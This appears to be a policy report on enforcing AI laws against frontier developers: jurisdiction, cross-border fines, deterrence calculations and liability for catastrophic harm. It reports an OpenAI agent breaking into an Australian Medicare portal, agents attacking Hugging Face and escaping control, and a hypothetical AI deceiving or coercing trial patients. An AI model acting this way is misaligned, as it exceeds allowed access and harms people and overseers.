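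Few governments can exert this kind of pressure. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance* (2024), distinguish countries that develop the most capable models, mainly the United States and China, from countries that mostly use them. Countries in the second group can regulate local businesses that build on foreign models, but only a handful of governments can enforce their rules against the foreign developers. Hacker and colleagues suggest that the others form coalitions to shape international technical standards, on which the EU AI Act relies. This could give smaller countries some influence over how developers test their models, if the developers want to sell in a market that requires those standards.

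Evidence for both effects is therefore limited. Large markets have influenced products, but there is little sign that they have stopped a developer from training a dangerous model for its own use. The Brussels effect is weakest for such models, because a developer does not need access to a foreign market to use a model internally.

### Which developers can relocate

A frontier developer needs very large numbers of advanced chips, enough electricity to run them and specialised staff. The United States can restrict exports of the leading chips even though factories in Taiwan make most of them, because it claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology. Japan and the Netherlands also restrict exports of the machines needed to make such chips. American developers do build abroad. OpenAI, for example, announced a large data centre project in the United Arab Emirates in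 2025, but it depends on American permission to export the chips. A country may therefore control the resources a developer needs in order to leave it.

Money and people are also harder to move than a registered office. The United States restricts American investment in some Chinese AI companies, and a government can apply its law to its own citizens abroad. Even a company that needs few chips may have trouble escaping its home country's laws. Manus, a start-up that built an AI agent on other companies' models, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it, China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese law.

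A large developer that sells worldwide is therefore unlikely to move everything. It can move a training run abroad or transfer a model to a foreign affiliate, which may be enough to avoid a law that applies only to local training. Laws that apply to sales in the United States or the EU would be much harder to avoid.

Small developers that modify published weights can relocate most easily, because they need fewer chips and may have no large market to lose. A company that spends years developing superintelligence without selling anything would also lose little if it were shut out of a market. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while planning to release no product before superintelligence. A government would have more influence over such a company through its investors and chip supply than through its customers. If another government supplied the money and chips,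 the company could move there, and that government might have little interest in enforcing another country's law against it.

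## Collecting penalties from a developer abroad

A country whose law applies to a foreign developer can fine it, but may have trouble collecting the money if the developer has no office, bank account or employee there.

### Why states do not collect each other's fines

International law gives states more freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad than to enforce those laws there. In the *Lotus* case (1927), a French steamer collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people. Turkey prosecuted the steamer's officer on watch when it reached Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey could apply its law to the collision, but that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. If the officer had sailed straight home to France, Turkey's law would still have applied to him, but Turkey could not have arrested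 him there without permission.

A government can ask foreign courts to help it collect a debt, but they usually refuse if the debt is a public penalty. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *The Antelope* (1825) that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". Most American states have statutes that let their courts enforce foreign money judgments, but these statutes exclude fines and taxes.

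Damages are easier to enforce abroad than fines because they compensate a private person. Suppose a Californian developer's model causes an accident in Germany. Victims who win damages in a German court could ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment, but a German regulator could not do the same with a fine for that accident. That gives a state a reason to let victims sue, though they can do so only after they have been harmed.

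Mutual legal assistance is the usual way to obtain evidence abroad. Under a treaty, one state asks another to collect documents, question witnesses or freeze assets for a criminal investigation. The other state can refuse on several grounds, such as a threat to its essential interests. A regulator imposing an administrative fine often cannot use these treaties.

Extradition means handing over a person for trial or punishment, so it can be used against executives and researchers but not companies. It normally requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, usually one that carries at least a year in prison. The two offences need not have the same name. In December 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business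 in Iran. She argued that Canada had no comparable sanctions against Iran. A Canadian judge ruled in 2020 that the allegation was essentially fraud, which is also a crime in Canada.

If one country made it a crime to train a superintelligence and another did not, the second would ordinarily refuse to extradite the researchers, unless they had also done something that both countries punish. Many countries, including France and China, also refuse to extradite their own citizens. A treaty could oblige these countries to prosecute those citizens instead.

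### The Clearview AI fines

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet into a database and sells searches of it to police and security agencies. European privacy regulators have repeatedly ruled against the company.

| Country | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million fine and an order to delete UK residents' data |
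| Italy | 2022 | €20 million fine and an order to delete Italians' data |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million fine |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million fine and an order to stop collecting data on people in France |
| Austria | May 2023 | Orders to delete the complainant's data and appoint an EU representative, but no fine |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million for not complying with the 2022 order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million fine and a ban on using Clearview |

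Clearview's fines in the EU total €95.7 million. By April 2025 the company had paid none of it, according to an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and Italy's IrpiMedia. The French regulator imposed a second penalty because Clearview had not complied with the order issued with its first fine, according to Willkie's *France imposes overdue GDPR penalty payment of €5.2 million upon Clearview AI* (2023). Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that three years after Italy's fine, the Italian regulator was still working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview officially.

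Claimants in the United States did better. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave people whose faces were in Clearview's database a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. They accepted shares partly because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment. European regulators might therefore have struggled to collect all their fines even with American help.

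Clearview did contest the British fine. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, had no jurisdiction because Clearview was serving foreign governments. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. According to the official summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), a private company does not escape privacy law merely because its clients perform state functions. A foreign company falls under the law if it carries out "behavioural monitoring" of people in the UK, which can consist of automatically collecting and sorting data for later use. The law also covers a company whose data processing relates to monitoring by its clients.

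The Court of Appeal listed Clearview's further appeal for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview argues that the law applies only to companies that do the monitoring themselves. If it loses, the first tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified. More than four years after the Commissioner imposed the fine, British courts are still deciding whether he had the power to do so. If they uphold it, he would then have to collect it from a company in the United States.

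Clearview also says that the British deletion order would put it out of business, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. This is surprising, because the company has ignored similar orders elsewhere. Clearview may be more willing to obey a final court judgment than a regulator's decision, or it may be making the claim only to help its appeal.

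In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act makes some privacy violations a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. noyb argues that the managers could face arrest, particularly if they travel to Europe. The United States looks unlikely to extradite them, because the maximum sentence is at best borderline for extradition and American law may have no equivalent offence. The complaint is only a request for prosecutors to act, and they have not publicly charged anyone. The Dutch regulator has also said it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*.

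### DeepSeek and OpenAI in Italy

Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In January 2025, the regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which stopped most new users from installing it. Existing users could keep using it, and the website remained available in Italy, at least at first. The regulator's intervention made the chatbot harder to get, but DeepSeek's business did not depend on Italy.

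DeepSeek did cooperate with Italy's competition regulator, which investigated whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can produce false information. The regulator closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. Better warnings cost far less than changing how a chatbot handles personal data, so this is weak evidence that DeepSeek would have accepted a serious penalty.

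OpenAI, by contrast, challenged its fine in the Italian courts. The privacy regulator had fined it €15 million in December 2024, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to tell people about it. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy over the relevant period. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine.

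OpenAI has European customers and a subsidiary in Ireland, so it would have had trouble ignoring Italy's fine. A business presence gives a state something to seize, but it also gives the developer a reason to contest the fine in court. Neither Clearview nor OpenAI ended up paying Italy, though only OpenAI had been excused by a court.

### The Medicare breach

A 2026 case in Australia shows that enforcement can stop well before anyone has to collect a fine. In June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents that date the breach to 19 June, Australian time. The agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a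 list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell the government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI said that between discovering the breach and reporting it, the company had been "validating and investigating the facts".

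Australia's Criminal Code applies to hacking from abroad if the result occurs in Australia, so OpenAI's location is no defence. Under section 478.1, a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data faces up to two years in prison. Running the agent may well count as causing the access, because the code requires only that the defendant's conduct substantially contributed to it. But the defendant must also have intended the access and known that it was unauthorised. Prosecutors would face much the same obstacle under the American hacking statute.

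Australian law makes it easier to attribute intention to a company, because prosecutors can rely on a corporate culture that encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law. They might use this against a developer that kept running agents after repeated break-ins. That argument would be harder to make about the Medicare breach, because OpenAI found it in a retrospective review only after the better-known attack on Hugging Face in July.

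Nobody has tested these arguments, because the Australian Federal Police did not open a criminal investigation. They said they had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The victim was the government, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had called the breach "completely unacceptable". OpenAI was also within reach, since it had staff in Australia and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry, where he apologised and supported mandatory reporting of such incidents.

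The inquiry sent the prime minister early advice in October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

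In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, with significant penalties for companies that do not report security incidents quickly. It also accepted 18 recommendations from a separate review by government agencies, including one to consider a failure-to-prevent offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. The government expects to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

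### France and the executives of X

French prosecutors have put pressure on individuals instead of waiting to collect a fine. In January 2025 they began investigating whether Elon Musk's social network X had manipulated its algorithms. They later widened the investigation to Grok, the chatbot Musk's company xAI runs on X, after it wrote posts denying the Holocaust and generated sexualised images of real people. The suspected offences include complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images. X denies wrongdoing.

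On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris office. They also asked Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to attend voluntary interviews in April. Musk did not attend. The US Justice Department reportedly refused to help the investigation, arguing that France was using criminal law to regulate free speech. American prosecutors might be more willing to help with a case about hacking or a weapon, where French and American law are more similar.

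A voluntary summons puts little pressure on a billionaire in Texas, but a warrant would limit where he could travel. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024. A judge set bail at €5 million and barred him from leaving the country. The next month, Telegram said it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. The timing suggests that the arrest was at least part of the reason. Durov is a French citizen who chose to fly to France. An executive who knows about a warrant can avoid arrest by staying out of that country and any others that would extradite them to it.

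### What a state can use when it cannot collect

In 2024, Brazil collected fines from X, a foreign technology company that had refused court orders to remove user accounts and had closed its Brazilian office, leaving no legal representative in the country. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block X. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk, and had about 18 million reais ($3.3 million) transferred from the two companies to the government. X appointed a representative, complied with the orders and paid its remaining fines, and Brazil restored access in October.

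**Local assets.** Seizing assets inside the country is the most direct remedy, because it needs no foreign court, but it works only if the company keeps assets there. Brazil took money from an affiliate, Starlink, which raises the fair objection that Starlink had not broken the orders. The Australian government wants companies to train models in Australia partly because it believes this would give it more influence over them. A data centre is harder to move than a bank balance, though a country that has worked to attract one may be reluctant to seize it.

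**Blocking.** Brazil's block worked because X had millions of Brazilian users and wanted them back. Blocking punishes local users as well as the company, and it has no effect on a model that a developer uses only internally.

**Local representatives.** A local representative gives regulators someone to notify, which would have saved Italy's regulator trouble with Clearview, but is not necessarily liable for the company's debts. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), the English High Court held that a claimant could not sue the representative a foreign company had appointed under privacy law for the company's violations. A legislature could require the representative to hold a deposit large enough to pay likely fines.

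**Customers and suppliers.** Sweden fined its own police authority 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch regulator warned companies that work with Clearview of "hefty fines", according to Fortune (2024). Such threats can close a local market to a developer, but a European regulator has no power over an American police force. Clearview's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that its 236 clients were all police, military, security or similar bodies. Suppliers can matter more, because Apple and Google can remove an app and a cloud company can stop renting out computers. A country without power over the developer may also lack power over these suppliers, unless they do enough business there to care.

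All of these methods can provoke the developer's home government. In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Moraes and raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50%. Its main complaint was the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, but it also cited Brazil's treatment of American technology companies. It lifted the sanctions that December. China retaliated against Canada for arresting Meng by detaining two Canadians days later. It released them in September 2021, when Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors and flew home, but it denied that the cases were connected.

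Australia would be taking a similar risk by punishing OpenAI heavily. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Washington had already criticized Australia's social media ban for children under 16 and other technology rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports for countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies. A government that wants to build its own AI industry could therefore lose far more by collecting a €20 million fine than by leaving it unpaid.

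## Whether fines outweigh the gains from breaking the rules

A developer that a state can catch and fine may still break the law if the fine is smaller than the gain.

### The largest fines the law allows

American AI laws cap penalties at a fixed sum per violation, while the EU caps them at a share of a company's turnover, or total revenue. The last column of the table shows how long a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, roughly OpenAI's recent pace, would need to take in enough revenue to cover the maximum penalty.

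| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10.5 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 10.5 minutes, then 32 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as New York | The same as New York |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |
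| EU AI Act, Article 99 (banned practices) | 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher | 26 days |
| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 1.6 seconds |

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies SB 53's penalty cap to missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists the same failures. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds failure to obtain an audit and sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a filed disclosure statement.

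In the EU, frontier developers should worry most about the European Commission's *Article 101*, which lets the Commission fine a model's provider for intentionally or negligently breaching the rules, giving it misleading answers or refusing it access to the model. National authorities impose the fines in activeMind.legal's *Article 99*, which also go up to 3% for many breaches involving AI systems and 1% for giving authorities misleading information.

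Legislators in California and New York considered larger fines. The California Legislature cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. New York's original figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York Law Journal (2025), which called the remaining stakes "modest", reported that the governor had pressed for the reduction.

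California also considered tying penalties to the cost of training. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that these penalties would have applied only if the violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or imminently threatened public safety. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, the first penalty could have reached $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's cap. Even for a developer with no sales, the maximum would have risen with compute costs, whereas the EU can fine such a developer no more than €15 million.

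### How the caps compare with revenue

OpenAI is a private company, and its revenue figures come mostly from leaks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who put revenue for July to September at $10 billion. OpenAI declined to comment. That quarter's revenue is equivalent to $40 billion a year, which is consistent with a rate of $50 billion by the end of September because sales were growing fast. It is harder to reconcile with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, whose unnamed sources had said in September that the rate was nearing $70 billion.

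The figure for Anthropic is more reliable because the company itself reported revenue of about $17 billion for the same quarter while preparing to sell shares to the public. At that rate, about $68 billion a year, Anthropic takes in revenue equal to SB 53's maximum penalty in less than eight minutes.

A fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about 11 days of revenue, or $1.5 billion for a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year. The Commission calculates the fine on the preceding year's revenue, so a fast-growing developer pays less than 11 days of its current revenue.

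The $2,500 penalty is harder to compare, because its total depends on how a court counts violations. California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. A $1 billion penalty against one defendant would require 400,000 violations.

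If a court counted the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents, the penalty would be only $200,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions that Hugging Face described, the penalty would be $42.5 million. A court could also count days, as one apparently did in *People ex rel. Flippo v. Silva* (2017), where the total came to $21,500. At one violation per day, it would take more than a thousand years to reach 400,000 violations.

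California could get much closer by counting misleading statements to the public as violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptively marketing pelvic mesh implants. The penalties were $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations of this law and a related one on false advertising. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). If the state proves this, the judge may consider OpenAI's assets and net worth when setting the penalty, according to LegalFix's *Section 17206*.

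### What it would take to deter an early release

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls $1 million per violation "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage compliance. This is plausible for duties that are cheap to obey and easy to check. Suppose a developer could save $200,000 by not publishing a safety framework. Anyone could see that the document was missing from its website, so the probability of punishment might be 80%. With a fine of $1 million, the expected penalty would be $800,000, four times the gain.

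The calculation is very different for a rule that delays a release. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027. That is about $26 billion a quarter. Suppose the company could release a model three months early by ignoring its own safety framework. If the early release raised revenue by 10% during those months and half of the extra revenue was profit, OpenAI would gain G = $1.3 billion.

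Let the probability of punishment, p, be 10%. The deterrence condition p × S > G then requires a fine S of more than

$1.3 billion ÷ 0.1 = $13 billion.

That is 13,000 times SB 53's cap. If the Commission fined OpenAI in 2028 on its 2027 turnover, the maximum under Article 101 would be $3.15 billion. A fine of that size would deter the early release only if the probability of punishment were above about 41%.

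A fine deters less the later it is paid. To investors who expect a return of 20% a year, a guaranteed payment of $3.15 billion in five years costs about $1.27 billion today, slightly less than the gain. A five-year wait is not unusual. Clearview has been fighting its British fine for more than four years.

The assumed gain may be too high, since ignoring a safety framework may save a few days instead of three months, and a bad accident could drive customers away. It may also be far too low. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a lead over its rivals raised that valuation by 1%, the gain would be $12.5 billion. The necessary fine would then be $125 billion, which is more than OpenAI expects to earn in 2027 and perhaps more than it could pay.

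### Why racing raises the gain

A developer without rivals gains from releasing early mainly by collecting the same revenue sooner. A developer in a race can also take customers, investors and staff from its competitors, or avoid losing its own.

Suppose two developers compete for profits of $20 billion a year. If both obey the safety rules, or both break them, each earns $10 billion. If only one breaks the rules, it earns $14 billion and the other earns $6 billion. Each developer is therefore $4 billion better off breaking the rules, whatever its rival does. If a violator has a 10% chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $40 billion to deter this. If a single company had the whole market and gained only $1 billion from releasing early, a fine above $10 billion would be enough at the same odds.

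When both developers break the rules, neither gets ahead and the public faces more risk. Each might therefore welcome a law that reliably stopped both. A law that applied to only one would leave that developer with $6 billion, which is why developers often object that foreign rivals will not have to comply.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins and teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger increased with the number of teams and with how much they knew about one another's progress. The model assumes that the winner takes everything, which has not been true of the AI market so far. But a developer that expects it to be true of superintelligence may think winning is worth almost any fine.

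### Evidence from day-care centres

*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes the best-known experiment on small fines, carried out at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The economists recorded late pick-ups for four weeks. Six centres then began fining parents who came more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. The fine was 10 shekels per child, just under $3 at the time. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

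Late pick-ups at the six centres rose over the next few weeks to about twice their earlier rate, and stayed near that level after the centres removed the fine in the seventeenth week. There was no such change at the other four centres.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something they could buy. Or they may have feared an unknown consequence, such as the centre refusing to keep their child, and learned from the fine that lateness would cost only 10 shekels.

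The second explanation fits AI companies better. A cautious lawyer has to imagine what a court might do until a law sets a cap of, say, $1 million, and then knows the largest possible fine. The first explanation could apply to employees whose sense of public duty would make them resist skipping a safety test, if their managers start treating the test as optional for anyone willing to pay the fine. But the experiment involved families at ten centres and a tiny sum, so it is not evidence that a $13 billion fine would make violations more common.

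### Evidence from companies

*What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, combined the results of 58 studies and found no consistent deterrent effect from punishment alone. Combinations of measures, such as inspections, penalties and help with compliance, had the clearest effect. Many of the studies could not separate the effect of a penalty from other differences between companies, so they are weak evidence that large fines fail.

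The evidence for inspections is stronger. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared California workplaces that the state's safety agency had randomly chosen to inspect with similar ones it had not chosen. They reported in 2012 that injuries were 9.4% lower at the inspected workplaces. Inspectors could impose fines, but these were small, and managers also learned from the visits what was wrong. The result suggests that a modest penalty can help if inspectors visit regularly, but no inspector regularly visits frontier developers in California.

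Share prices provide another test, because they show how much investors expect a fine to cost a company. Adrian Ford and colleagues studied a small sample of 25 fines under the EU's privacy law in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (2023). Share prices fell by about 1% on average within three days of the announcement. One percent of a large company's market value can be much more than the fine, so investors apparently expected other costs too.

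In July 2019, newspapers reported that Facebook would pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over privacy violations, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. Its shares rose by nearly 2% that day. Investors had expected a large fine, and the news removed the risk of something worse.

No published study seems to have measured how a frontier developer responds to a fine. The closest recent evidence is a study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), which scored 16 AI companies on voluntary commitments they had made to the White House, with no penalty for breaking them. The average score was just over 50% overall and 17% for protecting model weights. The scores reflect what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more than they said. They leave considerable room for improvement, but the study did not measure how much a fine would raise them.

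### Making fines follow the gain

Turnover-based fines solve part of the problem because they grow with the company, but a 3% maximum is still unrelated to what the company gained from the violation. The $13 billion fine in the example would be about 12% of OpenAI's expected turnover for 2027. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, allows fines of up to 10% of turnover and up to 20% for repeated violations, so a 12% fine is within the range of existing EU law. Regulators tend to stay far below such limits. The Commission's first fine against Apple under that act, in April 2025, was €500 million, well under 1% of Apple's turnover. The AI Act also requires fines to be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce them.

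Disgorgement, which means giving up the profits of wrongdoing, starts from the gain itself. California is seeking it from OpenAI. Disgorgement alone cannot deter a calculating company unless punishment is certain, because a company that is caught only ends up where it started. With p at 10%, the company expects to keep 90% of its gain. If the state adds a fine S, the condition becomes

p × (G + S) > G, or S > G(1 − p)/p.

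In the example, the company would have to return its $1.3 billion and pay a further $11.7 billion.

Some laws set the maximum fine at a multiple of the gain from breaking them. SB 763, a California antitrust bill from 2025, provided for fines of up to $6 million or twice the gain or loss from the violation, whichever was greater, according to the California Legislature. Federal courts can already impose fines of twice the gain or loss for most federal crimes, so a developer convicted under the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act might face such a fine. A fine of twice the gain deters only if the probability of punishment is above 50%.

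Courts would also have trouble measuring the gain. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so a judge would find no overall profit to measure. The judge could instead estimate the profit from one product or the safety costs the company avoided, but neither estimate would include a higher valuation or a technical lead.

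Daily penalties suit violations that continue after the authorities know about them, because punishment is then almost certain. California's AI Transparency Act, which deals with labelling AI-generated content, sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*. A year of violations would cost about $1.8 million, more than SB 53's maximum for a single violation involving catastrophic risk. SB 53's penalty section does not mention days, so a court would have to decide whether a developer that ignored its safety framework for a year had committed one violation or 365.

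In the early-release example, the company gains about $14 million a day during its three-month lead. A daily penalty above that amount would remove the reason to continue once the state had discovered the violation. It would do little if the state discovered the violation only after the three months were over.

### Reputation, investors and insurers

Supporters of modest fines can argue that developers who break the rules stand to lose more than the fine. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns developers that they also risk losing the public's goodwill. There is good evidence that publicity can improve compliance. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied the US workplace safety regulator's policy of issuing press releases about fines above a certain amount, comparing the effects of fines just above and just below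 that amount. One press release improved compliance at other workplaces nearby as much as 210 inspections would have.

But the size of the reputational loss depends heavily on who is harmed. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues found in 2008 that American companies caught falsifying their accounts lost more than seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. In a 2005 study of environmental violations, Karpoff and other co-authors found that share value fell by about as much as the legal penalties, which left almost no reputational loss. Investors can demand better terms from a company that has deceived them, whereas people living near a polluting factory often do no business with it. Most victims of an AI-assisted weapon would likewise have no dealings with the AI's developer.

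The Hugging Face incident is consistent with this. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the quarter in which its agents carried out the attack. Its sales then stopped growing in October and November, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Lost trust may have contributed, but the price cuts that The Straits Times describes may have too. Investors were still willing to value the company at more than a trillion dollars. They may become more demanding if it lists its shares in 2027 as planned, since shareholders could then sue if a concealed incident lowered the share price.

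Insurers can make customers reduce risks by charging them more or refusing to cover them. They are unlikely to do this in response to the risk of fines, because insurance often does not cover fines. California's insurance code even bars insurers from paying for a company's defence when the Attorney General sues it for penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Adir International v. Starr Indemnity* (2021). The rule makes the company pay its own penalties, but it also leaves insurers with no financial reason to watch for the violations.

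### Penalties so far

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined a frontier developer under a statute written specifically for AI, partly because the laws are new. The Commission could not impose fines under Article 101 until August 2026. Sun (2026) observes in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)* that binding rules on frontier models are arriving faster than enforcement, and that the most prominent interventions have used older data protection laws.

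Sun reports that a court annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. A developer considering a violation therefore has no record of AI fines from which to estimate how likely a fine is or how large it would be, and may reasonably assume that both the probability and the amount are low.

A private lawsuit cost one developer much more. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That was about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. American copyright law would have allowed a jury to award up to $150,000 per book if the copying was wilful. That month, Anthropic also raised $13 billion from investors, who valued the company at $183 billion.

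## Harms too large for punishment after the event

Even if a legislature set fines higher than any gain, the threat would be too weak to deter the largest harms, because no company has enough money to pay for harms that large.

### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets releases a model that could cause $10 trillion in harm. A court could hold the developer liable for the full amount, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, or 1% of the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how defendants behave when they can't pay in full for the harm they might cause.

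One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may spend too little on safety if it does.

If the developer's release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, and a precaution that halves the risk is worth $5 billion to society. But the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million (0.001 × $100 billion). Halving the risk saves it an expected $50 million, so it will not spend more than that on the precaution.

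That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a company that took reasonable care pays nothing. Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because taking the precaution saves the developer its whole expected loss of $100 million. The developer would spend up to twice as much on safety as under strict liability, but still far less than $5 billion.

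After human extinction, no court or claimant would remain. The developer's staff would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful. But Gabriel Weil, a law professor, points out in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that they would give less weight to their own deaths than they should give to the deaths of eight billion people.

### Damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for a catastrophe that did not happen when a smaller accident shows that they risked one. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages on top of the victim's compensation.

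He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and they fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the developer released a system that would deceive or coerce people, and a more capable system with the same flaw might have done much more harm.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages S that one victim would receive:

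S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA).

N is the expected harm, at the time of release, from outcomes too large for anyone to collect damages. CP is the victim's compensation, and CT is the total harm the developer could be expected to cause and pay for. EP measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all the harms the developer could pay for.

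Suppose a release has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $50 trillion in harm. N is then $500 million. Suppose also that there is a 1-in-100 chance of a near miss that causes $200 million in compensable harm, and that EP equals EA. CT is $2 million (0.01 × $200 million), so the punitive damages are

$500 million × ($200 million ÷ $2 million) = $50 billion.

The developer has a 1% chance of paying $50 billion, so on average it pays the $500 million that the risk is worth.

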